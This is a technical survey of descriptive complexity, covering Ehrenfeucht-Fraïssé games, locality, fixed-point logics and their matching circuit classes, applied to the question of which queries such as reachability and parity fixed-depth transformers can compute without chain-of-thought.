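# Logical limits on iteration and what fixed-depth transformers can compute without chain-of-thought

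## The question and the terms it needs

Transformers are the neural networks inside almost all current large language models. A transformer runs a text through a stack of layers, and the number of layers doesn't depend on the text's length. Logicians have worked with a similar restriction since the 1970s. A formula of first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is", has a fixed number of quantifiers. No such formula can express some simple questions about networks and databases, because answering them requires repeating a step as many times as the input demands. Descriptive complexity, the branch of computer science that matches logics with classes of computational problems, supplies the tools for comparing the two restrictions.

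Reachability is the standard example. Take a graph with four vertices, a, b, c and d, and three one-way edges: a → b, b → c and c → d. Is there a path from a to d? *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic* (Grundke and Röger, 2026) works through this graph in rounds. The first round collects every pair (x, y) with an edge from x to y: (a, b), (b, c) and (c, d). Each later round adds a pair (x, y) if some edge leads from x to a vertex z and the pair (z, y) is already in the collection. Round two adds (a, c) and (b, d). Round three adds (a, d), which shows that there is a path from a to d. Round four adds nothing, so the procedure stops.

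On a chain of n vertices, the same rule needs n − 1 rounds. A faster rule combines any two collected pairs (x, z) and (z, y), which doubles the maximum path length with each round. It needs 1 + log₂ n rounds (Immerman 2005, *Progress in Descriptive Complexity*). In ten rounds, the first rule finds paths of up to 10 edges and the second finds paths of up to 512. A solver limited to ten rounds will therefore miss a path of 513 edges with either rule. This limit has only been shown for these two rules, and a cleverer procedure with a fixed number of steps might find paths of any length.

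A transformer that answers in one pass also has a fixed number of steps, because it has a fixed number of layers. Which yes/no questions can a single transformer, with fixed depth and weights, answer correctly on inputs of every length? Are reachability and related problems outside that set for the same reason that first-order logic cannot express them?

The bounded version of the question is whether a model can be right on every input up to some length, and it matters at least as much in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, point out that a model that fails on arbitrarily long inputs may still meet this standard, and that the length may be large enough for ordinary use. The depths of real models are modest but not tiny. The paper's examples are OLMo 7B, a small open model with 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1, with 80. Because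 every real model has a limited context window, the answer to the bounded question can be "yes" even when the answer to the unbounded one is "no".

### Structures, queries and logics

A finite structure is a finite set of elements, called its universe, with named relations on those elements and possibly names for some of the elements. A graph is a finite structure whose elements are its vertices. The relation E(x, y) holds when an edge runs from x to y, and s and t are names for two vertices. A relational database is also a finite structure, and its tables are the relations.

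A query is a yes/no question that applies to every finite structure of a given kind, such as "is there a path from s to t?" for graphs. The word also covers definable relations, such as the set of all pairs (x, y) with a path from x to y. A formula expresses a query only if it gives the right answer on every such structure, whatever its size. The difficulty comes entirely from needing one formula that works for every graph, since finding a formula for any single graph is trivial.

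First-order logic, FO, builds formulas from the relations of the structure, equality, "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and the quantifiers ∃x ("there is an element x") and ∀x ("for every element x"). Its variables stand for elements, never for sets or for whole paths. A short example is ∃x ∃y (x ≠ y ∧ E(x, y)), which holds in graphs with an edge between two different vertices. Immerman (1999), in *Descriptive Complexity*, also shows how far FO can get with distances:

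dist₁(x, y) ≡ x = y ∨ E(x, y)

dist₂(x, y) ≡ ∃z (dist₁(x, z) ∧ dist₁(z, y))

dist₄(x, y) ≡ ∃z (dist₂(x, z) ∧ dist₂(z, y))

The first formula holds when a path of at most one edge leads from x to y. The second allows up to two edges, and the third up to four. Each doubling nests the existing quantifiers inside one more, so the quantifier rank (the depth of nesting) grows by one. Rank 10 is enough for paths of up to 1,024 edges. Reachability would need a single formula that covers paths of every length, and no formula of first-order logic (FO) does this.

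It would be a mistake to conclude that FO fails at everything people do step by step. In school addition the carry moves from digit to digit, and on long numbers it can move a long way. Yet Immerman gives a first-order formula for it. Write two binary numbers A and B with the least significant bit on the right. A carry arrives at position i exactly when

∃j (A(j) ∧ B(j) ∧ i < j ∧ ∀k ((i < k ∧ k < j) → (A(k) ∨ B(k)))).

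In words, a position receives a carry if both numbers have a 1 at some position to its right, which creates the carry, and every position in between has at least one 1, which passes the carry along. The formula has two quantifiers no matter how long the numbers are. So an iterative method for a task is weak evidence that the task needs iteration, which one has to prove case by case.

The first extension of FO adds counting through the majority quantifier M, where Mx φ(x) is true when φ holds for more than half of the elements. For example, if S(x) means "position x carries a 1", then Mx S(x) holds in strings with more ones than zeros. *On Uniformity Within NC¹* (Barrington, Immerman and Straubing) defines M this way, while *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) requires only "at least half". Both definitions let the logic express the same things,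 since "at least half satisfy φ" is the same as "it is not the case that more than half satisfy ¬φ". FO(M) denotes first-order logic with this quantifier, an order on the elements and arithmetic on their positions.

Majority adds no repetition, and other operators exist for that purpose. The transitive-closure operator TC takes a relation and follows it for any number of steps, so reachability becomes

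[TC E](s, t).

TC applies to any relation that a formula defines, including relations between pairs or longer tuples of elements. Its deterministic version, DTC, follows a step from x only when it is the only step from x. On the chain a → b → c → d, both [TC E](a, d) and [DTC E](a, d) hold. If we add an edge from b to a fifth vertex, [TC E](a, d) still holds, but [DTC E](a, d) fails because b now has two outgoing edges. FO(TC) and FO(DTC) are first-order logic extended with TC and DTC, respectively.

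The least fixed-point operator, LFP, is more general. It turns the rounds of the opening example into part of a formula:

[LFP P(x, y): E(x, y) ∨ ∃z (E(x, z) ∧ P(z, y))](s, t).

Here P is a new relation that starts out empty. Each round evaluates the formula after the colon for all pairs, using the current P, and the pairs that satisfy it form the next P. The process ends when P stops changing. Every occurrence of P in the formula must be under an even number of negations, so that a pair never drops out of P once it is in. A structure with n elements has only n² pairs, so at most n² rounds can add anything, and in general the number of rounds is at most polynomial in n. FO(LFP) is first-order logic with this operator.

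Immerman writes FO[t(n)] for the set of queries that one can express by writing a fixed block of quantifiers t(n) times in a row for structures of size n. Plain FO is the case where t(n) is constant. Reachability is in FO[log n], by the doubling rule.

### Why a text counts as an ordered structure

A string is a finite structure whose elements are positions. The relation ≤ gives their order, and for each symbol, another relation holds at the positions carrying that symbol. In Immerman's example, 01101, the universe is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, and the relation S for "this bit is 1" holds at 1, 2 and 4. A language model's input has the same form, but with a larger alphabet of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words.

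A graph must be encoded as a string before any machine can work on it. A common encoding goes through all n² ordered pairs of vertices, writes 1 for an edge and 0 for no edge, and then appends the numbers of s and t in binary. For the four-vertex chain this gives 0100 0010 0001 0000, then 00 for s and 11 for t. The encoding puts the vertices in an order, although the answer to the reachability query does not depend on which order is used.

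A structure with such a total order on its elements is called an ordered structure. The order lets us treat elements as numbers and add arithmetic relations, either i + j = k and i × j = k or the single relation BIT(i, j), which is true when bit j of the number i is 1. Immerman proves that, in FO with an order, BIT is exactly as expressive as addition and multiplication together. FO with the order alone expresses strictly fewer queries than FO with order and BIT. Senellart and Gnatenko (2026, *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*) have checked this by computer in a library of formal proofs. Without an order, even FO(LFP), which can iterate, cannot express whether a graph has an even number of vertices, because it has no way to go through them one at a time.

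### Circuits, uniformity and the matching classes

The other side of the comparison is circuit theory. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that takes n bits as input and outputs one bit. The size of a circuit is how many gates it contains. Its depth counts the gates along the longest route from any input to the output. Depth measures parallel time because gates that do not depend on each other can work simultaneously.

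AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with "and", "or" and "not" gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. NC1 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows in proportion to log n. L contains the problems that a deterministic machine can decide with about log n bits of working memory, enough to remember a few positions in the input. NL is defined the same way, except that the machine may guess. P contains the problems that a deterministic machine can decide in polynomial time.

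Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Barrington and colleagues note that, without further conditions, even AC0 contains problems that no computer can solve. If the answer to such a problem depends only on the length of the input, each circuit can have the correct answer for its length built in. A uniformity condition prevents this by requiring one simple procedure to construct the circuits for all lengths. Their condition is strict, requiring that a machine with time proportional to log n be able to answer questions such as "what type of gate is number a?" and "does gate b feed into gate a?". Under this condition they proved that FO with order and BIT expresses exactly the problems in AC0, and that adding the majority quantifier gives exactly TC0. The same issue arises for transformers, because a theorem that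 uses different weights for every input length does not closely match real models, which have one set of weights.

In *Languages That Capture Complexity Classes*, Immerman matched L with FO(DTC) and P with FO(LFP). Moshe Vardi independently proved the result for P. Immerman also matched NL with FO(TC). The matches on ordered structures, using the uniform versions of the circuit classes, are as follows.

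| Logic | Class | Resources | A query in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FO with arithmetic | AC0 | constant depth; and, or, not | a given bit of the sum of two binary numbers |
| FO(M) | TC0 | constant depth; majority gates as well | whether a string has more ones than zeros |
| FO(DTC) | L | logarithmic memory | whether s reaches t along a path that never branches |
| FO(TC) | NL | logarithmic memory with guessing | whether s reaches t |
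| FO(LFP) | P | polynomial time | whether a given circuit outputs 1 on a given input |

The queries in the last three rows are complete for their classes, which makes them, in a precise sense, the hardest ones there. The classes themselves form a chain:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P.

Only the first step in the chain has been proved strict, by showing that no AC0 circuit family computes majority. The August 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta) lists whether TC0 equals P as an open question, so every later step is open too. Most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ, and many claims about the limits of transformers depend on that expectation.

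### One forward pass through a transformer

Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the computation in a form that suits proofs. The input is a string of n tokens. The model first turns the token wᵢ at position i into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the same for all positions. This vector is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the token and one that depends on the position:

xᵢ = WE(wᵢ) + PE(i).

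Without the second part and without any masking, the model would have no access to the order of the text.

Each layer then has two stages. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. From each vector xᵢ the layer computes three new ones by multiplying with matrices that training has fixed: an attention query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, divided by the square root of their length. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

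αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ),

and position i receives the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ. A layer runs several such computations, its attention heads, side by side, and adds their results to the vector already at position i.

Averaging lets a single layer answer the majority query, which no AC0 circuits can compute. Suppose all scores are equal, so that each weight is 1/n, and the value is 1 wherever the token is "b" and 0 elsewhere. The average is then the fraction of b's in the text, and comparing it with 1/2 answers the query.

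The second stage applies a small network to each position's vector separately. The network multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. Most models also rescale the vectors at certain points, and a proof's conclusions can depend considerably on how it treats this rescaling.

The output of each layer is the input of the next, up to layer L. The answer comes from the vector at the last position. For a yes/no query, the model computes one number from this vector and accepts if the number is at least 1/2. A language model uses the same vector to choose the next token. In language models, a mask restricts attention so that position i receives information only from positions up to i, and only the last position has access to the whole text. All positions within a layer can be computed in parallel,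 so a longer text adds parallel work, but the number of layers that must run in sequence stays at L.

Theorems about this model differ mainly in two idealisations, so it helps to check which ones a result assumes. The first concerns attention. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) notes that softmax weights are never exactly 0 and, with more than one position available, never exactly 1. Hard attention is easier to analyse and comes in two forms. "Unique" hard attention puts all the weight on a single position with the highest score, while "average" hard attention divides the weight equally among all positions tied for the highest score. Softmax approaches the average form as all the scores are multiplied by a larger and larger number.

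The other idealisation is precision, the number of bits used for each number in the computation. Constant precision means a fixed number of bits for all input lengths. Real hardware works this way, but an attention weight of 1/n rounds to zero once the input length n is large enough. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a head with constant precision can give nonzero weight to only a bounded number of positions. They therefore let the precision grow in proportion to log n, which is about the number of bits needed to write down a position number (20 bits for a text of a million tokens). This log precision has become a common choice. Unlimited precision makes the model stronger, but few researchers consider it realistic.

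Everything so far concerns one pass, but a language model can also write a token, append it to the input and run again, as often as needed. Chain-of-thought is the use of such intermediate tokens before the final answer. Each token requires another full pass through the L layers, and later passes can read earlier tokens, so the number of dependent steps grows with the number of tokens written. Most current models reason this way on hard problems. Limits on a single pass therefore apply to these models as a whole only when they answer directly, and otherwise apply only to the computation of each token.

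### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Proofs in logic can show that no formula of a given kind expresses a particular query across structures of all sizes. These proofs apply to transformers only when another theorem translates every transformer of some type into a formula of that kind. Those transformers then cannot compute any query that the logic cannot express. The translation may not work in reverse, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many FO(M) sentences have no transformer that computes them. Some impossibility results for transformers are unconditional, while others hold only if two complexity classes differ.

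A construction, by contrast, shows that a transformer can solve a problem. Someone specifies the weights by hand and proves that the resulting model answers correctly, perhaps only up to a certain input length. Theorists can also study what a model gains from more iteration. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly before it answers, whereas filler tokens, which carry no content, add positions to compute in without adding depth. Comparing these with chain-of-thought helps to separate the effect of more sequential steps from the effect of more computation in general.

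None of this settles what a model will learn, because training may never find a suitable set of weights even if one exists. For this reason, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) leaves chain-of-thought aside and studies what gradient descent, the usual training method, finds for the plain architecture. Training experiments can vary depth, data and input length one at a time, but if a trained model fails, the cause may be the data or the optimiser rather than the number of layers. Tests of released models are closest to actual use but hardest to interpret, because a correct answer on a short path is compatible with every asymptotic limit, and a wrong answer can have causes unrelated to depth.

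## Queries that first-order logic cannot express without iteration

Proving that first-order logic (FO) cannot express a query requires ruling out infinitely many formulas, whereas a single formula is enough to prove that it can. *Elements of Finite Model Theory* (Libkin, 2012) traces the central result to Ronald Fagin, who proved in 1974 that no first-order formula expresses transitive closure on finite structures. Aho and Ullman rediscovered the result in 1979 and brought it to the attention of computer scientists.

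The compactness theorem is an older tool for such proofs. It states that if every finite part of a collection of first-order sentences is true in some structure, then the whole collection is true in some structure. Suppose a first-order sentence Φ expressed connectivity. For two different vertices c and d, add to Φ the sentences "no path of one edge leads from c to d", "no path of two edges leads from c to d", and so on. Any finite part of this collection is true in a long enough path with c and d at its ends, so some graph must satisfy the whole collection. That graph would be connected and yet have no path from c to d, a contradiction. But Kolaitis (2003) explains in *On the Expressive Power of Logics on Finite Models* that the graph supplied by the theorem may be infinite. The argument therefore does not rule out a first-order sentence that expresses connectivity on finite graphs.

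To prove that no first-order sentence expresses a query on finite graphs, logicians use quantifier rank. For every number k, they show that there are two graphs that satisfy the same sentences of rank k or less, but the answer to the query is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. The pair has to change with k, because every finite graph has a sentence that is true only of that graph and its isomorphic copies.

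### A game that measures quantifier rank

Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, play the Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé game on two structures A and B for k rounds. In each round, Spoiler picks an element of either structure, and Duplicator picks an element of the other. Duplicator wins if the same equalities and relations hold among the elements picked in A as among the corresponding elements picked in B. By the Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé theorem, Duplicator has a winning strategy if and only if A and B satisfy the same first-order sentences of quantifier rank k or less.

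Each round uses up one level of quantifier nesting. If ∃x φ(x) is true in A and false in B, Spoiler picks an element of A that satisfies φ. Any element Duplicator picks in B fails φ, and φ has one fewer level of quantifiers. For a universal quantifier, Spoiler picks a counterexample in the structure where the sentence is false.

Spoiler wins the two-round game on the orders 1 < 2 < 3 and 1 < 2 by first picking the middle element of the longer order. Duplicator must answer with the first or last element of the shorter one. If Duplicator picks the first, Spoiler picks the element below the middle, and Duplicator has no lower element to answer with. If Duplicator picks the last, Spoiler picks the element above the middle, and Duplicator has no higher element to answer with. This strategy corresponds to the rank-2 sentence "some element has one element below it and another above it".

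Libkin proves that Duplicator wins the k-round game on any two linear orders of length at least 2^k, so no first-order sentence of quantifier rank k distinguishes them. Kolaitis gives the exact threshold, which is 2^k − 1 elements.

Duplicator trivially wins with zero rounds. Suppose the claim holds for k rounds, and consider k + 1 rounds on two orders that each have at least 2^(k+1) − 1 elements. Spoiler's first pick leaves p elements on its left and q on its right.

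- If p is smaller than 2^k − 1, Duplicator picks the element of the other order that also has exactly p elements on its left. At least 2^k elements then remain on the right in both orders.
- If q is smaller than 2^k − 1, Duplicator does the same from the other end.
- If both are at least 2^k − 1, Duplicator picks a middle element, which also leaves at least 2^k − 1 elements on either side.

In every case, the two left parts are either equally long or both long enough for k more rounds, and the same is true of the two right parts. So Duplicator can play the remaining rounds as two separate games, answering left picks on the left and right picks on the right. The two games cannot conflict, because everything on the left comes before everything on the right in both orders.

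Below the threshold, Spoiler wins by halving the orders. In a three-round game on orders of 7 and 6 elements, Spoiler first picks the fourth element of the longer order, which has three elements on each side. Whichever element Duplicator picks in the shorter order, one side has at most two elements. Spoiler then uses the remaining two rounds to distinguish that side from the corresponding three elements, as in the small example. On orders of 7 and 8 elements, Duplicator can survive all three rounds.

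No first-order sentence expresses evenness, including sentences that use the order. For every k, a linear order with 2^k elements and one with 2^k + 1 elements agree on all sentences of quantifier rank k, but only one of them has an even number of elements. For rank 10, for example, the orders have 1,024 and 1,025 elements.

### From evenness to connectivity

A standard reduction from the parity of linear orders shows that first-order logic cannot express connectivity, so no new game is needed. The reduction, given by Libkin, turns an order into a graph by drawing an edge from each element to the one two places later. The second-to-last element points to the first, and the last points to the second. With five elements this gives the single cycle 1 → 3 → 5 → 2 → 4 → 1. With six it gives two cycles, 1 → 3 → 5 → 1 and 2 → 4 → 6 → 2. In general the graph is connected exactly when the number of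 elements is odd.

A short first-order formula defines these edges from the order. If a first-order sentence Φ expressed connectivity, we could replace every E(x, y) in Φ with that formula to get a first-order sentence true in exactly the orders of odd length. No such sentence exists, so Φ cannot exist. First-order logic cannot express reachability either, because putting "for all s and all t" in front of a reachability formula would express connectivity on these graphs.

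The argument still works if Φ may use an order on the vertices, since first-order logic with order cannot express evenness, but it fails if Φ may also use addition on the vertices' positions in that order.

Kolaitis lists further queries on finite graphs that FO cannot express, including whether a graph has a cycle, can be drawn without crossing edges, can be coloured with k colours, or has a closed walk that uses every edge exactly once. Euler showed that the last depends on whether every vertex has an even number of neighbours, so the obstacle is counting. Reachability looks different because it doesn't involve counting. Locality shows this distinction, but games alone do not.

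### Locality

Winning strategies for Duplicator become harder to find as structures get more complicated. Many proofs avoid the search by using the fact that whether a first-order formula holds depends only on what lies within a bounded distance of the elements it mentions and on which small patterns occur in the structure. Distance is counted in links, where two elements are linked if they appear together in a tuple of some relation. The neighbourhood of radius r around an element consists of all elements within r links of it, together with the relations among them.

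By Hanf's version of locality, no sentence of rank k separates two structures if we can pair off their elements so that partners have identical neighbourhoods of radius at least (3^k − 1)/2. Libkin gives the exact radius required as 2^(k−1) − 1, which is 15 for k = 5.

No first-order sentence of quantifier rank 5 can distinguish the connected graph formed by one cycle of 64 vertices from the disconnected graph formed by two cycles of 32. In both graphs, the radius-15 neighbourhood of every vertex is a path of 31 vertices centred on that vertex. Both graphs have 64 vertices, so any one-to-one pairing between them matches vertices with isomorphic neighbourhoods. The same argument applies to higher ranks if the cycles are longer.

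This proof requires the two structures to have equally many elements of every local kind, so it also works for logics that can count, and Libkin uses it for them. On graphs without an order, FO with counting still can't express connectivity, so counting doesn't substitute for iteration there.

Gaifman's version works inside one structure and applies directly to reachability. A formula φ(x, y) of rank k gives the same answer for any two pairs of elements whose neighbourhoods of radius 2^k − 1 look the same. Suppose a long chain of one-way edges contains two vertices a and b, with a before b, far from each other and from both ends. The neighbourhoods of (a, b) and (b, a) look the same, because each consists of two separate, identical stretches of chain, so the formula gives both pairs the same answer. A reachability formula would have to accept (a, b) and reject (b, a), so it cannot exist.

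Another consequence of locality gives a shorter proof that FO cannot express reachability. If every vertex of a graph has at most some fixed number of edges, then any relation that an FO formula defines on the graph has a bounded number of different degrees, however large the graph is. In a chain of n vertices, every vertex has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge. In the chain's transitive closure, the vertices have n − 1, n − 2, ..., 0 outgoing edges, which are n different degrees, so no FO formula can define it for all n. The bound also holds when the formula may use an extra relation of small degree, such as "y comes right after x in a list", so adding such a relation does not make reachability expressible.

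### Reachability on a path of eight edges

Take the path v₀ → v₁ → … → v₈ and the one-step and doubling rules from the opening example, now written as formulas:

S(x, y) := E(x, y) ∨ ∃z (E(x, z) ∧ S(z, y))

T(x, y) := E(x, y) ∨ ∃z (T(x, z) ∧ T(z, y))

The table follows both rules round by round, starting from empty relations.

| Round | S: longest path found | S: pairs so far | T: longest path found | T: pairs so far |
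|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 4 | 26 |
| 4 | 4 | 26 | 8 | 36 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | nothing new | 36 |
| 6 | 6 | 33 | | |
| 7 | 7 | 35 | | |
| 8 | 8 | 36 | | |
| 9 | nothing new | 36 | | |

The pair (v₀, v₈) enters T in round 4 because (v₀, v₄) and (v₄, v₈) entered in round 3. Those two pairs came from four paths of two edges, which came from the eight single edges. Rule S takes eight rounds to add the same pair.

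The r-th stage of a rule is the relation after r rounds. Immerman's *Descriptive and Computational Complexity* defines the inductive depth of a rule as the largest number of stages it needs on any structure of size n. IND[t(n)] is the set of queries that some first-order rule defines with depth at most proportional to t(n). Rules that define the same query can have different depths, and the query that S defines also has a rule of smaller depth.

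The distance formulas dist₁, dist₂ and dist₄ are essentially rule T written out for a fixed number of rounds, with a quantifier rank of about log₂ d for paths of at most d edges. Fagin, Lenchner and colleagues (2022), in *On the Number of Quantifiers as a Complexity Measure*, cite a matching lower bound of log₂ d minus a constant, so no formula on plain graphs can have a much lower rank. The rank needed for reachability therefore grows without limit, but very slowly. Rank 20 is enough for every graph with a million vertices. For the bounded version of the question, this slow growth matters more than the impossibility result. Transformer constructions use the same doubling from layer to layer.

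Low rank does not by itself mean a short formula. If each doubling writes the previous formula twice, a formula of rank 20 has 2²⁰ − 1 quantifiers, more than a million. Immerman, in *Upper and Lower Bounds for First Order Expressibility*, avoids the duplication with universal quantifiers:

P_d(x, y) := ∃z ∀u ∀v (((u = x ∧ v = z) ∨ (u = z ∧ v = y)) → P_{d/2}(u, v)).

The formula requires a midpoint z with a path for each half, but the path condition appears only once. This takes three quantifiers each time the path length doubles, or about 60 for a path of a million edges. Fagin and colleagues reduced this to 3 log₃ d (about 1.9 log₂ d) plus a constant for a path of length d. The variables can also be reused, so five are enough for paths of any length.

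### Repeated quantifiers as parallel time

Every doubling in this formula uses the same quantifiers in the same order, which is the kind of repetition that FO[t(n)] measures. To turn rule T into a repeatable block, Immerman uses quantifiers with conditions: (∀z. M) φ stands for ∀z (M → φ), and (∃z. M) φ stands for ∃z (M ∧ φ). The block is

(∀z. ¬E(x, y)) (∃z) (∀u, v. M₂) (∃x, y. M₃),

where M₂ is the condition that (u, v) is (x, z) or (z, y), and M₃ is the condition x = u ∧ y = v. If there is an edge from x to y, the condition in the first part is false and the whole formula is true at once. Otherwise the formula picks a midpoint, goes through both halves, and renames each half back to (x, y) so that the next copy of the block can continue. After the last copy comes a formula that is always false. On the path of eight edges, four copies are enough.

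Immerman's theorem connects this kind of repetition to computing time:

FO[t(n)] = IND[t(n)] = CRAM[t(n)].

CRAM stands for "concurrent random access machine", an idealised parallel computer. It has many identical processors that work in lockstep and share one memory. All of them can read or write any memory word in a single step, and if several write to the same word, the lowest-numbered processor succeeds. CRAM[t(n)] is the set of queries that such a machine answers in time proportional to t(n), with a number of processors polynomial in n. The theorem covers all time bounds t(n) that grow at most polynomially and the machine can compute fast enough. It assumes an order on the elements and the BIT relation.

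Suppose the repeated quantifier block uses k variables. *Parallelism*, a textbook chapter on the theorem, assigns one processor to each of the n^k ways to choose their values. The machine works from the innermost quantifier outwards. For ∃x, the machine first sets the memory cell for each choice of the other variables to 0. Every processor whose value of x makes the rest of the formula true then writes a 1 there. For ∀x, the cell starts at 1, and any processor that finds a counterexample writes a 0. Each quantifier takes three steps regardless of the structure's size, so t(n) copies of the block take time proportional to t(n).

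In the other direction, a first-order rule describes the machine's whole run. It defines a relation VALUE(p, t, x, r, b), which holds when bit x of register r in processor p equals b after step t. A fixed formula determines the values at each step from earlier ones. Reading from memory is the hardest case, because the formula has to identify the last step at which any processor wrote to that address and the lowest-numbered processor that wrote to it then. One round of the rule corresponds to one step of the machine. It remains to turn a rule back into a repeated block, which works in general as it did for rule T.

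Plain FO is the case of constant parallel time. Repeating log n times gives AC1, the class of problems that circuits with the gates of AC0 solve in depth proportional to log n. Polynomially many repetitions give P. *Time, Hardware, and Uniformity*, by Barrington and Immerman, extends the correspondence. The number of variables in a formula corresponds to the amount of hardware, and extra relations on position numbers correspond to looser uniformity conditions. A new kind of quantifier, such as majority, corresponds to a new kind of gate.

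### How much repetition is known to suffice

The theorem gives a way to sort queries by the number of dependent steps that some known method needs.

| Repetition known to suffice | Queries | Resulting class |
|---|---|---|
| constant | a given bit of a sum; a path of at most three edges | AC0 |
| log n | reachability | AC1 |
| polynomial in n | alternating reachability; Horn satisfiability; the output of a given circuit | P |

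Alternating reachability is a game on a graph. Each vertex belongs to one of two players, and its owner chooses the next edge when the game reaches it. A player who cannot move loses. The query is whether the first player can force a win from a given vertex. Grädel, in *Finite Model Theory and Descriptive Complexity*, computes the winning vertices in stages. Stage zero contains the second player's vertices with no outgoing edges. Each later stage adds the first player's vertices with at least one edge into the set so far, and the second player's vertices whose edges all lead into it. On a graph with n vertices, the process ends within n stages.

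There is no known way to apply doubling to this game. Doubling splits a path at its midpoint into two shorter paths, but a winning strategy branches at every vertex where the opponent has a choice.

Horn satisfiability is nearly the same problem. Its input is a list of rules such as "X holds if Y and Z hold", and the rules are contradictory if they imply a falsehood. In Grädel's translation, one player picks a rule that would establish the current statement, and the other picks one of that rule's premises to challenge. Both problems are complete for P, so if log n repetitions were enough for either, they would be enough for every problem in P. Most complexity theorists doubt this, but nobody has ruled it out.

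The table therefore lists upper limits, and a better method could move a query up. It also measures only the depth of a computation, not the total work. Grädel gives an algorithm that solves alternating reachability on a sequential computer in time proportional to the size of the graph, but no known method can do most of that work in parallel.

### What order and arithmetic change

Most of the proofs above concern graphs whose vertices are unordered. A computer's input is always ordered, and the locality method is useless on ordered structures. The relation x < y links every two elements, so the neighbourhood of radius 1 around any element is the whole structure.

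Arithmetic goes further and makes some queries easy. If the elements carry the numbers 1 to n and formulas can use addition, evenness takes one line:

∃x ∃y (x + x = y ∧ ¬∃z (y < z)).

This sentence is true when the last element is twice some other element. It gives the right answer whichever element has which number.

Iteration does not make up for the lack of an order. Consider a set with no relations, and a least fixed-point rule for a relation P(x, y). The rule treats all elements alike, so at any stage P contains all equal pairs or none of them, and all unequal pairs or none of them. At most two stages can therefore add anything, whatever the size of the set. Relations between more elements allow more patterns of equality, but the number of patterns still does not depend on the size of the set. Plain FO can express any fixed number of stages, so on such sets FO(LFP) expresses no more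 than FO does, and neither can express whether the set has an even number of elements. Immerman notes that FO(LFP) without order also cannot express whether a graph has an even number of edges.

An order can help FO express queries whose answers do not depend on that order. Libkin presents an example by Yuri Gurevich in which the elements are all the subsets of a finite set X, and the only relation is inclusion. FO cannot express whether X has an even number of members, but it can if the subsets are given any order. The order on the one-member subsets also orders the members of X, so a formula can require a subset that contains the first member, omits the second, continues to alternate, and omits the last. Such a subset exists exactly when the number of members is even. However, Immerman reports a theorem of Grohe and Schwentick that FO formulas with order remain local as long as their answers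 do not depend on the order chosen. Reachability is not local, so an order alone is not enough to express it.

Games also prove much less on ordered graphs. Immerman shows that with an order, rank 2 + log₂ n is enough to express every property of graphs with n vertices. A formula of rank log₂ n can state that x is the i-th vertex. Two more quantifiers are enough to list which vertices have edges between them, and the full formula is a long "or" over all graphs that have the property. For a million vertices the rank is 22, although the formula would be astronomically long. Rank arguments therefore cannot show that a query on ordered graphs needs more than about log n levels.

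This is one reason to count quantifiers instead of nesting levels. For example, the query "some vertex has both an incoming and an outgoing edge" has rank 2 but needs three quantifiers. In 1981, Immerman described a game on two sets of structures for counting quantifiers, but it saw little use for forty years. Fagin, Lenchner and colleagues rediscovered it in *Multi-Structural Games and Number of Quantifiers* (2021) and determined how many quantifiers it takes to separate linear orders of different sizes. *Parallel Play Saves Quantifiers* (2024) adds upper bounds for linear orders and binary strings. These results are still far from a lower bound for reachability with arithmetic.

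The original game remains a complete method in principle, because Kolaitis proves that whenever FO cannot express a query, suitable pairs of structures exist for every rank. It is hard to find these pairs, and to find a strategy for Duplicator that also keeps sums and binary digits matched.

In the early 1980s Miklós Ajtai, and independently Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, the query of whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Furst, Saxe and Sipser fix most of the input bits at random. A circuit of constant depth and polynomial size then simplifies until its output depends on only a few of the remaining bits, but parity still depends on all of them. FO with order and BIT expresses exactly the problems in uniform AC0, so it cannot express parity. The proof does not rely on uniformity, so adding more relations on position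 numbers does not help. These formulas can easily express whether the length n is even, because that depends only on n and not on the symbols.

Because first-order logic cannot express parity, even with order and arithmetic, it cannot express reachability either. Given a string of n bits, draw two rows of vertices, "even" and "odd", each numbered from 0 to n. If bit i is 0, edges run from vertex i − 1 to vertex i within each row. If it is 1, they cross to the other row. The path from vertex 0 of the even row ends in the odd row exactly when the string has an odd number of ones. For the string 101, the path crosses to the odd row, stays there, and returns to the even row. Each edge depends on a single bit, so a first-order formula can define the graph. A formula for reachability would therefore give one for parity. The result holds even for graphs that never branch, since each vertex here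 has at most one outgoing edge.

By Immerman's theorem, no procedure on a CRAM with polynomially many processors can find paths of arbitrary length in a fixed number of steps. This rules out the cleverer rule that the opening example left possible. Fagin and colleagues also cite a direct bound on the size of constant-depth and/or/not formulas for paths of k edges, which must be at least n raised to a power proportional to log k.

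Stronger statements are much harder to prove once an order is present. Immerman showed that, without an order, formulas of rank 2^√(log n) cannot express what a given circuit outputs, although n repetitions of a block are enough. That bound grows faster than any power of log n. If it also held with an order, some problems in P would have no fast parallel solutions. Whether such problems exist remains one of the main open questions in complexity theory.

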